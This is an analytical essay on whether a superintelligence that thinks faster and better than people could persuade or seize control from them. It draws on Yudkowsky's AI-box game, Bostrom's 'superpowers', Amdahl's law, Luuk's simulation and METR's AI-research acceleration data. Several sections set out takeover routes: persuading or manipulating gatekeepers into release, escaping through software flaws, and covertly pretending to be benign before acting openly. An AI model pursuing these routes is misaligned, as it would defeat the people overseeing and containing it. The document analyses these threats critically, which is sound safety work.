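# Superintelligence as a faster and better mind, and what follows for persuasion and control

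## Speed, quality and the argument for control

In July 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote that a machine which "thinks both faster and better than a human" could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. Later writers call such a machine a superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost all intellectual domains. Many arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) go from the same premise, that the machine outpaces and outthinks people, to the conclusion that it could talk them into anything or take control from them in some other way. One can accept the premise and still doubt that the conclusion follows.

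The sentence comes from an invented dialogue that Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians mailing list (*AI-Box Experiments*, 2002). One speaker proposes keeping a new AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other thinks the programmers are the weak point, because an AI beyond human level would make them want to let it out. When a reader asked what any of this could prove, Yudkowsky replied that people kept proposing to build an AI and hold it until it convinced them that it was "Friendly", his word for an AI with benign goals, and said they could not imagine any words that would sway them against their will. To show them wrong, he played the AI in private chats, with a sceptic as gatekeeper. He talked his way out both times in 2002, but he kept the transcripts secret, and in his rules for the game he calls the results "strictly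 anecdotal evidence". He also restates the disputed claim there without the word "probably", and rightly calls it a "very strong claim".

### Faster, better, more numerous

"Faster" and "better" are different properties. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), gave each its own name and added a third. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing mind or group. (Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, keep short entries on all three with page references to the book: Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* and Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence*.)

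A large company shows how the three forms differ. It can design every part of a smartphone at once, which no single person can do, so it has something of the collective form. But no number of employees will write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity in Einstein's place. Both examples come from *Are corporations superintelligent*, a post on the same forum. Bostrom distinguishes the forms by their "direct reach", the tasks each is good at straight away. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for a reading group on the book, adds that he thinks their "indirect reach" is the same, since any of the three could in time build the others. This matters for the argument about control because, if he is right, a machine that speed alone would not make persuasive might still become persuasive later by building another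 form.

These ideas are older than their names. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers quickly and at some stage to take control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, places this passage near the start of a timeline of such arguments. I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, then defined an "ultraintelligent machine" by quality, as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He also expected electronic pulses to be perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, but still thought the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once.

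Good called this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge quoted this condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and thought that Good had failed to pursue it. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over years of the captive's own time, the captive would surely find some "helpful advice" that incidentally opened the door. If a master took ten seconds to type a reply, the captive would have nearly four months to plan the next message. Vinge called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and distinguished it from the "strong" kind, which speed alone would not produce. He suggested that a dog's mind run at very high speed might never reach one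 human insight, even after experiencing a thousand years of a dog's life. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind.

David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) gave the argument the form in which academic philosophers now usually meet it. He uses AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Neither definition includes speed, because Chalmers does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence. But he does show how the two could compound. Suppose that a machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that each successor does the same. By an outside clock, the generations take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so there would be infinitely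 many generations within four years. Physics rules that out, as Chalmers says. After twenty generations, the machine would be about a million times faster but not quite seven times more intelligent, if "seven times more intelligent" means anything. Even in an example designed to make both explode, speed grows far more than quality, so it matters a great deal which of them makes a system persuasive.

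### The hardware figures

The case for speed usually begins with components. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces Bostrom's list. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can exchange signals optically at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second, 2.5 million times faster. Slow nerves also limit the brain's size. If any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a signal and an answer within 10 milliseconds, a brain cannot be much larger than a tenth of a cubic metre, while an electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet.

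Other items on the list depend on the mind being software. A digital mind can copy itself onto any available hardware, the copies can share a goal and swap memories, and an engineer can change one part of the mind and see what happens. These abilities matter more for the collective and quality forms of superintelligence than for speed.

The figure of 200 firings a second is a peak rate, and it is less certain than its frequent use suggests. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* notes that popular articles give anything from under one to 200 firings a second, without references. Laboratory averages are probably about ten times too high, because electrodes tend to miss the roughly 90% of neurons that stay silent during a recording. Correcting for this makes the brain look even slower.

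The more serious problem is on the electronic side, because a chip goes through many clock cycles for each thought. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post from the period when Nvidia's H100 was the newest AI chip, estimates the speed of a language model. One large matrix multiplication, the model's basic operation, takes at least about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work efficiently. A model with 100 layers needs about 200 of these in a row, so each new token (a word or a piece of one) takes about 20 milliseconds. That gives about 50 tokens a second, not far from human reading speed, on hardware whose clock ticks more than a billion times a second. The figures are out of date, but the reasoning still holds because each token has to wait for the one before it. Serving thousands of users at the same time does not shorten the wait for any of them. In Bostrom's terms,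 it makes the system more numerous but no faster.

One reader replied with a design in which every connection of the network has its own circuit, and estimated that it could run about a million times faster than a brain. Building it for a model the size of GPT-3 would take as much silicon as about 310,000 H100 chips. The post's author called the idea speculative. Still, the exchange distinguishes what physics allows from what existing machines can do. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a recent restatement of the original claim that addresses only what physics allows. It holds that the laws of physics permit geniuses who think tens of thousands of times faster than people, if not millions or billions.

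The speed of the brain's components is also a poor guide to how fast a person thinks and acts. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that people turn information into behaviour at about 10 bits a second, while their senses gather about a billion. Nobody has explained the gap. It leaves plenty of room for minds faster than ours, but it is also a reason not to infer the speed of any mind, human or artificial, from the speed of its parts.

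### AI in December 2026

The strongest AI systems of December 2026 are ahead of people in some domains and behind them in others. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that AI writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A single system can also be uneven. Waymo's driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), but in the same month California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. The definition of superintelligence requires a lead in almost all domains, which no public system has.

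### Four steps from thinking to control

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The system thinks faster and better than people do.
2. It therefore models people better than they model it.
3. It can therefore get them to choose as it wishes.
4. It therefore gains control.

Yudkowsky's sentence skips the second step. The steps concern only ability, which a system could have and never use. Whether a superintelligence would want control is a separate question with its own literature.

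Theory about speed and quality is relevant to step 1, as are tests of what existing systems can do. Few people dispute that a machine could in principle think faster than a person, but it is harder to say what it would mean for one to think better.

Chalmers gives the clearest statement of the move to better models of people. He argues that an AI++ would reverse-engineer human psychology and so work out which communications would lead its keepers to give it access. He thinks it would not even need to talk to them, since a store of human texts would let it model much of their psychology. He therefore advises anyone who wants to contain such a system to stop information from leaking in as well as out. Research on how predictable people are bears on this argument. More thought improves a forecast only as far as the data and the subject allow, and if chance or private circumstances settle much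 of what a person does next, even the best possible model will predict poorly. But step 2 requires only that the machine's model be better than a human's. A machine that correctly predicts 60% of someone's choices has a better model than a human observer who predicts 55%, even though it is wrong two times in five.

Being able to predict something does not guarantee being able to control it. A meteorologist can predict a storm without being able to move it, and a perfect model of a stubborn gatekeeper might predict that no message will work. Chalmers's reasoning assumes that at least one message would persuade the gatekeeper, and that a machine with superior modelling would find it. *About the AI box experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people are far more intelligent than cats but still cannot take over a cat's mind, least of all through a terminal suited to cats. The comparison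 is weaker than it looks, because cats have no language, which is how people get each other to do complicated things on purpose. But it does show that a large gap in intelligence is not sufficient for control, which also depends on the channel and the listener. Controlled experiments on persuasion are the most direct evidence here, but they test today's AI systems on people who mostly have little at stake.

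Step 4 has the least evidence. Nobody can test it by experiment, so writers rely on analogies, games and observations of what AI does once people use it widely.

### Bostrom's superpowers

*Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom's list of six "cognitive superpowers", the classic link between the first and last steps of the argument. Intelligence amplification lets a system improve itself. Strategising lets it pursue distant goals and overcome opposition. Social manipulation lets it escape human control, win support and encourage people to act as it prefers. Hacking lets it steal hardware and money, and is another way to escape confinement. Technology research yields weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity pays for the rest. A system need not begin with all six, since one that is strong at AI research could build its own social skills.

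The list makes persuasion one route to control among several. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI first improves itself, then prepares covertly, pretending to be nice and escaping if it has to, and only then acts openly. A system that can escape through a software flaw does not need to persuade its gatekeeper. The masters of Vinge's captive take its advice because it helps them, so it barely needs persuasion either. Pointing to these other routes is the best answer a defender of the argument has to an experiment that finds AI moves opinions only a little. Yudkowsky and Soares's companion site similarly suggests that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, since groups of people have often gained one from fairly small leads in science or planning.

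Bostrom, however, counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A system that could out-argue every lawyer and salesperson alive, one at a time, might still fall short, because its opponents include institutions, rival AI systems and people who share information. If a system meets this standard, control follows almost by definition, so the difficult question is whether better thinking would be enough to get it there. Some critics object that "intelligence" has by then become another word for power. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the argument hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, includes a "Superpower" premise under which the system has both "cognitive and physical means" to bring everything on Earth, including people, under its control. Thinking supplies the cognitive means,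 but the system would still have to acquire the physical ones.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size that separates humans from other apes and the enormous power that followed. Davis answered that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, rather than what a person is to a mouse. The evolutionary record contains both kinds of case, so it does not show which a machine would resemble.

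### Influence and control, persuasion and manipulation

Much of the disagreement about steps 3 and 4 comes from using one word for both influence and control. Influence is a measurable change in what people believe or choose, while control is the ability to bring about chosen outcomes reliably, even when people resist. A message that raises average agreement with a policy from 50 to 55 on a scale of 0 to 100 has influenced its readers, but its sender still cannot make any particular reader do what the sender wants.

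How much control a persuader can gain depends on whose consent is needed. Suppose that a persuader has a 90% chance of winning over any one person, and that all ten members of a committee must agree to release the AI. If they decide independently, the chance of success is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Now suppose that the persuader has only a 1% chance with each person, but any one of 200 employees can release the AI. The chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. A weak persuader facing a badly designed safeguard can therefore be more likely to succeed than a strong persuader facing a well-designed one. Both calculations assume that people decide independently, but colleagues warn one another and can also persuade one another. Under the 2002 rules, one gatekeeper decides alone and may not consult friends. Yudkowsky also proposed variants with a committee, including one in which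 the AI speaks to each member in secret and the members may report the conversation to the others, truthfully or not.

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, including by deception. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. The AI in Yudkowsky's game may use either. The person playing it is free of the ethical limits that usually govern argument and may lie about anything, but tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI does not count as a win, because the release has to be voluntary. In Chalmers's first example of how an AI+ might get out, the machine tells its keepers that it could cure diseases and save people who will otherwise die in the coming days. If the machine is honest, this involves no manipulation, and the keepers might correctly believe it and let it out for good reasons.

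The distinction matters because the defences differ. Checking a system's claims against independent sources helps against lies, but it doesn't protect people from an excellent, truthfully described offer made by a system whose other plans nobody has asked about.

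## What faster thinking can and cannot achieve

A mind is fast only in comparison with something else. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) considers an agent that observes its surroundings, thinks and acts. If the agent and its surroundings both run a thousand times faster, nobody could tell without an outside clock. If only the surroundings speed up, the agent can make better-informed decisions, provided it has the computing power to process the extra information, but it has less time to reason about each one. If only the agent speeds up, its surroundings seem to slow down. It can think longer about each observation, so it reasons better, but by its own clock it waits longer for new information. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what any mind can do with a limited amount of information, though he says this is "much less clear" than the limit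 on how much information a mind with limited computing power can use.

The argument about control concerns a machine that thinks faster than the people around it. Hutter accepts part of this argument, since he expects such a machine to make better decisions in a given amount of human time, but he does not think that more speed must keep producing more intelligence. He distinguishes a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level, and he describes a case with only the first. Software people live in a simulated world, and all extra computing power goes into running the whole simulation faster. The inhabitants notice no change because their surroundings speed up along with their thoughts. People outside see them move faster and faster until nobody can follow what they are doing,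 but neither group sees anyone become more intelligent.

Speed also stops helping at a skill ceiling, the level beyond which more intelligence doesn't improve performance. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe is easy to learn, and a player who thinks a million times faster can still only draw against it. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it would take far more computing than anyone can do. Hutter's mathematical measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all possible environments, also has an upper bound. He doubts that people are near it but says he cannot rule it out.

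### One minute in a conversation

Suppose a machine thinks a million times faster than a person, as Vinge's captive did. If the person it is chatting with stops typing for one minute, the machine has about 1.9 years to think. A one-hour chat gives it 114 years. If the person types for half of that hour at 40 words a minute, the machine receives 1,200 words, or about ten for each year of thought. Even if the person gave away information at the 10 bits a second that *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* estimates for human behaviour, the machine would receive 36,000 bits in the hour, less than five kilobytes.

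In 1.9 years a machine could study everything the person has published, draft thousands of replies and search each for weaknesses. It could not learn whether the person slept badly or has just promised a colleague to be careful, unless something in the text revealed it. More thinking would let the machine infer more from the evidence it has, but new evidence would still arrive only as fast as the person types.

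Fast minds are also limited in how much they can tell slow ones. Hutter imagines them feeding slow minds information "at the maximal digestible rate", but once a machine writes faster than a person reads, more speed doesn't let it tell that person more. (One experiment tested the effect of an AI's ordinary throughput advantage by slowing it to human writing speed.) Any further advantage with that reader has to come from the quality of each message. The person could receive, with no visible delay, a reply that took the machine two subjective years to write, and the advantage depends on how much better that reply is than one that took ten minutes.

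### What a longer thought is worth

Chess gives the clearest measure of what faster thinking achieves, because programs can play thousands of games at different speeds. Elo ratings measure players' strength, and the gap between two ratings predicts the score. A long-standing rule of thumb in computer chess is that doubling a program's thinking time gains it 50 to 70 points. A 60-point lead means an expected score of about 58.5%, counting a draw as half a win. A million-fold increase in thinking time is about 20 doublings, which at 60 points each would add 1,200 points and raise the expected score to 99.9%. The actual gain would be smaller, because doubling helps less at long thinking times as more games end in draws.

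Speed does improve the quality of thought, but each further gain requires a much larger increase in speed. Going from one second of thought to two helps at least as much as going from six months to a year. Chess also overstates the value of speed, because everything a player needs to know is on the board and the rules specify exactly what each move does, so more thought can always be useful. Even in chess, a player who starts at a large enough disadvantage, such as a missing queen, must first use skill to make up for it.

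Language models show similar returns. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), and reported that it solved 74% of the problems in a hard school mathematics competition with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, so 64 times as much work removed about a third of the errors. Letting a scoring program choose among 1,000 attempts raised the score to 93%. The leading models have long since mastered that competition, but these results are still a useful example of how much extra work helps.

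Thinking time can also be measured by how much training it replaces. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how AI could speed up technology, cites two estimates. In a simple board game, a program with ten times the training needed only about a fifteenth of the thinking to play as well. For language models, researchers found in 2023 that each technique for thinking longer could replace about a tenfold increase in training, but required somewhat more than ten times the thinking. For comparison, GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. On those figures, longer thinking can close only part of the gap between a model and its successor. The 2023 estimate predates models trained to reason at length, so it is probably too low for current ones.

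Making many attempts helps most when the results are easy to check. A machine can try a thousand proofs and keep the one that a proof checker accepts. A machine trying to persuade someone can also draft a thousand messages, but it can only guess how the reader will respond to each, and it can send only one of them first.

### Amdahl's law

A long plan consists of thinking and of everything else, and faster thought shortens only the thinking. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the point about parallel processors in 1967. Let p be the share of the original time spent thinking, and s the factor by which thought speeds up. The thinking then takes p/s of the original time, the rest still takes 1 − p, and

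total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If a plan takes 90 days at human speed and thinking makes up 10% of it, the other 81 days go to things such as waiting for replies, deliveries or permission. Instant thought would not shorten those 81 days, so the plan could go at most 1.11 times as fast. If thinking made up 99% of the plan, only 0.9 days would remain, and the plan could go at most 100 times as fast.

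| Share of thinking in a 90-day plan | Duration with thought 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster | Ceiling on total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.9 days | 81.1 days | 81.0 days | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 49.5 days | 45.5 days | 45.0 days | 2 times |
| 99% | 9.8 days | 1.8 days | 0.9 days | 100 times |

For most plans, a machine that thinks a hundred times faster than people gets almost all the benefit that a million-fold speed-up could give. The exceptions are plans that consist almost entirely of thinking. People also tend to overlook the part of a task's time that isn't spent thinking. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a person running at ten times normal speed who finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but this is true only if the web pages also load ten times faster.

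The formula assumes that the machine follows the same steps a person would. The best objections to it concern this assumption, but it helps to know first which steps are slow.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares intelligence to the pilots of an air force, who are of little extra use once the planes run out. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and lists five things that would hold them back:

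- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and people answer at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, even a vastly better forecaster sees only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, clinical trial rules, habits and the behaviour of governments.
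- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and every bit a computer erases costs some minimum of energy.

The first three apply to a persuader as much as to a biologist. The fourth depends on the AI's aims. Amodei says he is describing an AI with good aims, which would not want to break laws or harm people. An AI with bad aims would obey a rule only as far as someone enforced it. His list is therefore less reassuring about a hostile superintelligence than about the pace of medicine.

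He also expects the limits to loosen over time. Intelligence is "heavily bottlenecked" at first, in his view, but later gets around the limits, for example by designing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. He also thinks that a lack of good ideas causes much of what looks like waiting. Biologists had known since the 1980s of the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, but took about another 25 years to see that they could repurpose it. He takes this as a sign that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. This is only one case, and it favors his argument, because missed ideas that were impossible to test at the time leave no such story.

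Institutions also cause delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a key American meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Faster thinking would not have shortened that notice period, though changing the rule would have.

The same essay points out that slow institutions are a problem for the people who run them. When technology speeds up and human decisions do not, it is as if everyone were awake for less of the day. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis, believed that the US government would have chosen a different and far riskier course if it had had only 24 hours to decide. Amdahl's law describes how long a plan takes, but in a contest it also matters who has to react to whom. A machine that has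 to wait 81 days for its plan to mature may still succeed if each surprise along the way gives its opponents only ten minutes to respond.

### A model of slow tests

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, turns the argument from waiting into a simulation. An agent searches through a list of hypotheses, some of which it can test only after confirming others. Many of the hypotheses lead nowhere. Luuk models intelligence as the ability to choose well. With probability β the agent tests the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. An ordinary agent has a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one has a β of 0.9. Each test takes the same time for either agent.

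If a fraction r of the available hypotheses would work, the chance that the next test succeeds is β + (1 − β)r, where β is 0.1 for the ordinary agent and 0.9 for the superintelligent one. When half the hypotheses would work, the ordinary agent succeeds 55% of the time and the superintelligent one 95%, only 1.7 times as often. When one in a hundred would work, the rates are 10.9% and 90.1%, a ratio of 8.3. However hard the problem, the ratio can never exceed nine (0.9/0.1).

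Luuk argues that this creates a dilemma for anyone who expects a sudden takeover. In an easy version of the simulation, the superintelligent agent finished 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one. Adding three useless hypotheses for every real one raised its lead to 7.5 times, but only because the ordinary agent slowed down so much. The superintelligent agent's own time went from 12 steps to 13. A large advantage over people therefore does not imply a quick result, and where each test is slow, the result is slow for everyone. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests took 100 units each, compared with 9.4 when they took one, although the two settings also differed in other ways. In drug development, making a candidate drug takes days or weeks, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years.

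He then added institutional delays by making the agent wait for authorisation at the ten hypotheses that the most others depended on. When tests were quick and digital, this cut the superintelligent agent's lead over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The superintelligent agent had wasted so little time on bad ideas that compulsory waiting made up most of its total time, which is another form of Amdahl's law.

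Much of this follows from the assumptions. No agent can choose better than perfectly, so a cap was certain, and the figure of nine comes from setting the ordinary agent at 0.1. Against an agent that picks almost at random, the cap is 1,000 times, and the measured lead reached 82. More seriously, intelligence in the model never reduces the resources a test takes, whereas good experimenters can invent one test that settles several questions or find the answer in existing data. Luuk says that the simulation is not an empirical model of real AI systems and that it leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone. He replies that the results of reasoning must still be tested eventually, as with the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and did not detect until 2012. The finding about authorisation depends less on these choices, because a rule that makes everybody wait two days slows a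 fast worker proportionally more than a slow one.

Luuk makes an exception for purely digital domains. Trial and error can be fast and parallel where a test is just another run of a program, and a system that needs only software to reach something important, such as a bank's transfers or a cloud service's settings, may do so before anyone reacts. He recommends putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring physical keys or approval by several people through separate channels. He recommends the same approach against persuasion, because persuading one operator achieves little if no operator can authorise anything important alone.

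Each message to a person is a test, and the result comes back in seconds or days, which is slower than testing a program but faster than a clinical trial. A machine that talks to many people through copies of itself can quickly learn what works on people in general. But it can learn what works on a particular gatekeeper only from that gatekeeper's replies, which come one at a time.

### AI research as a test case

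AI research should be one of the fields that faster thinking helps most, since its experiments run on computers. Fast machines also now do much of the field's thinking. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the company's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

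The figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where faster thinking is likely to help most. Readers also cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

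Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of AI progress. She reasons that progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power for training, so to double the pace alone, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, the required speed-up may now be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. If Cotra is right, people who do everything ten times faster make progress only about twice as fast, even in a field made almost entirely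 of software.

Unlike Amdahl's law, her formula lets more thought replace some of the missing experiments, so extra speed always brings some gain. Making labour a million times faster would speed up the discovery of algorithms about a thousand times, whereas Amdahl's law would limit the gain to a factor of two if half the time were spent thinking. The formulas give similar results for small speed-ups but very different ones for a superintelligence.

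Economists describe this difference by the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another and zero when each is useless without more of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from the spending of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 when they treated all computing power for research alike, which means that thinking can largely replace experiments. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically no different from zero, when they counted only how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run. On that estimate, more thinking without more large experiments achieves nothing. They had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company always used one third as much computing power for research as for training. Nobody yet knows which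 estimate is closer to the truth, so it remains unclear whether a lack of large experiments would limit what faster thinking can achieve.

Part of Anthropic's acceleration may also have come from running more experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power. Counting that extra power separately brings AI's own share of the acceleration below half. In the model he uses, ten times the labour with no extra computing power would make software progress about 3.5 times as fast.

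Defenders of a fast takeoff can point to METR's other conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. He adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. According to Lorica, the conclusion has a one-year horizon. That is long enough to matter for AI policy, but we can infer little from it about what happens at a million-fold speed-up.

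In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's article, the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, and the company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements may be compatible. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Cotra assumes, AI could be doing a great deal of work just to keep the index rising at its old rate. But the October report deserves more weight for the period it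 covers, because it relies on a measurement rather than an executive's account of recent success.

### Running slow steps in parallel, simulating them or avoiding them

Defenders of the argument from speed can reasonably reply that a clever agent would change the slow steps.

A superintelligence could run tests in parallel. Suppose the 81 days of waiting in the first plan consist of nine tests of nine days each. If no test depends on another and there is equipment for all nine, the waiting shrinks to nine days. People thinking at ordinary speed would then finish in 18 days instead of 90, and an instant thinker would finish in nine. If the tests come in three rounds, each needing the results of the one before, the waiting takes 27 days however fast anyone thinks. Amodei expects many of the great discoveries in biology to be independent, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. Luuk thinks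 knowledge mostly builds on earlier knowledge. Both can be right, since separate discoveries may each require a long chain of steps.

A faster mind could simulate experiments instead of running them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that research will accelerate most where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics and computational biology, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. But a simulation's accuracy is limited by what its builder knows. A machine could rehearse a conversation a million times with a simulated gatekeeper, but how much the rehearsals helped would depend on how accurately it had modeled that person.

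A superintelligence could also avoid the bottlenecks. One reader who replied to Amodei's essay on LessWrong did not see how anyone could be confident that most of his bottlenecks have no way round, given that machines would put more thought into the problem than all of civilisation has yet spent on any topic. Another suggested that humanoid robots alone would make experiments at least ten times faster than working through people. The first point is hard to refute or to turn into a prediction, because nobody can list every possible plan and check whether each contains a slow step. It also depends more on the quality of thought than on its speed, because a mind has to recognise a shortcut as well as have time to look for it, and Vinge's fast dog would never find one. A machine that can recognise shortcuts could use the 1.9 years between two messages to look for a plan that does not need the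 gatekeeper.

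## What better thinking means, and whether one superior mind is the right model

A well-known argument from computer science holds that what looks like better thinking, such as spotting a shortcut, differs from faster thinking only in how long it takes. In 1936 Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols by following fixed rules, modelled on a person calculating with pencil and paper. Computer scientists generally accept that this machine could carry out any computation that any computer can. A person with enough paper and unlimited time could follow the same rules. So if a superintelligence is a program, a person could in principle work out by hand everything it would ever think. Hutter accepts a strong form of the premise, that everything in nature is computable, including the human mind.

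A language model of GPT-3's size performs roughly 350 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A person could do these by hand, but at one every ten seconds, without sleeping, they would need about 110,000 years for a single token and more than a million years for ten. In any contest with a deadline, a speed difference that large is, for practical purposes, a difference in kind.

The argument also assumes that the person already has the program. Without it, the person has to search. Someone could list every possible text in order of length and check whether each one proves a given theorem, which would eventually find a proof if one exists. But the list is enormous. Heylighen (2026) calculates in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that there are 10^2000 ways to write 500 words with a vocabulary of 10,000.

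Better thinking can mean knowing which possible solutions to skip. Suppose a solution takes 30 steps, and at each step one mind sees two promising options while another sees ten, with the right one always among them. At one sequence a second, the first mind can try all 2^30 of its sequences in 34 years. The second needs 10^30 seconds, and even if it thinks a million times faster, it needs more than a million times the age of the universe. In principle, speed can make up for lower quality, but the speedup needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. Sometimes no speedup is enough, and Hutter notes that on realistic learning problems, many AI methods improve with more computing power only up to a point and then stay below the best possible performance.

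### Solving problems and reaching goals

In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one whose description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

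Critics say that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals makes the argument for control too easy, because a more intelligent system is then more powerful by definition. The usual evidence that machines are becoming more intelligent is that they solve more problems, such as proofs and programming tasks, and skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee power. An argument that moves from this skill to success at reaching goals equivocates, because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that on the goal-based definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He also notes that physicists do not run the world, and he thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get many people to work together.

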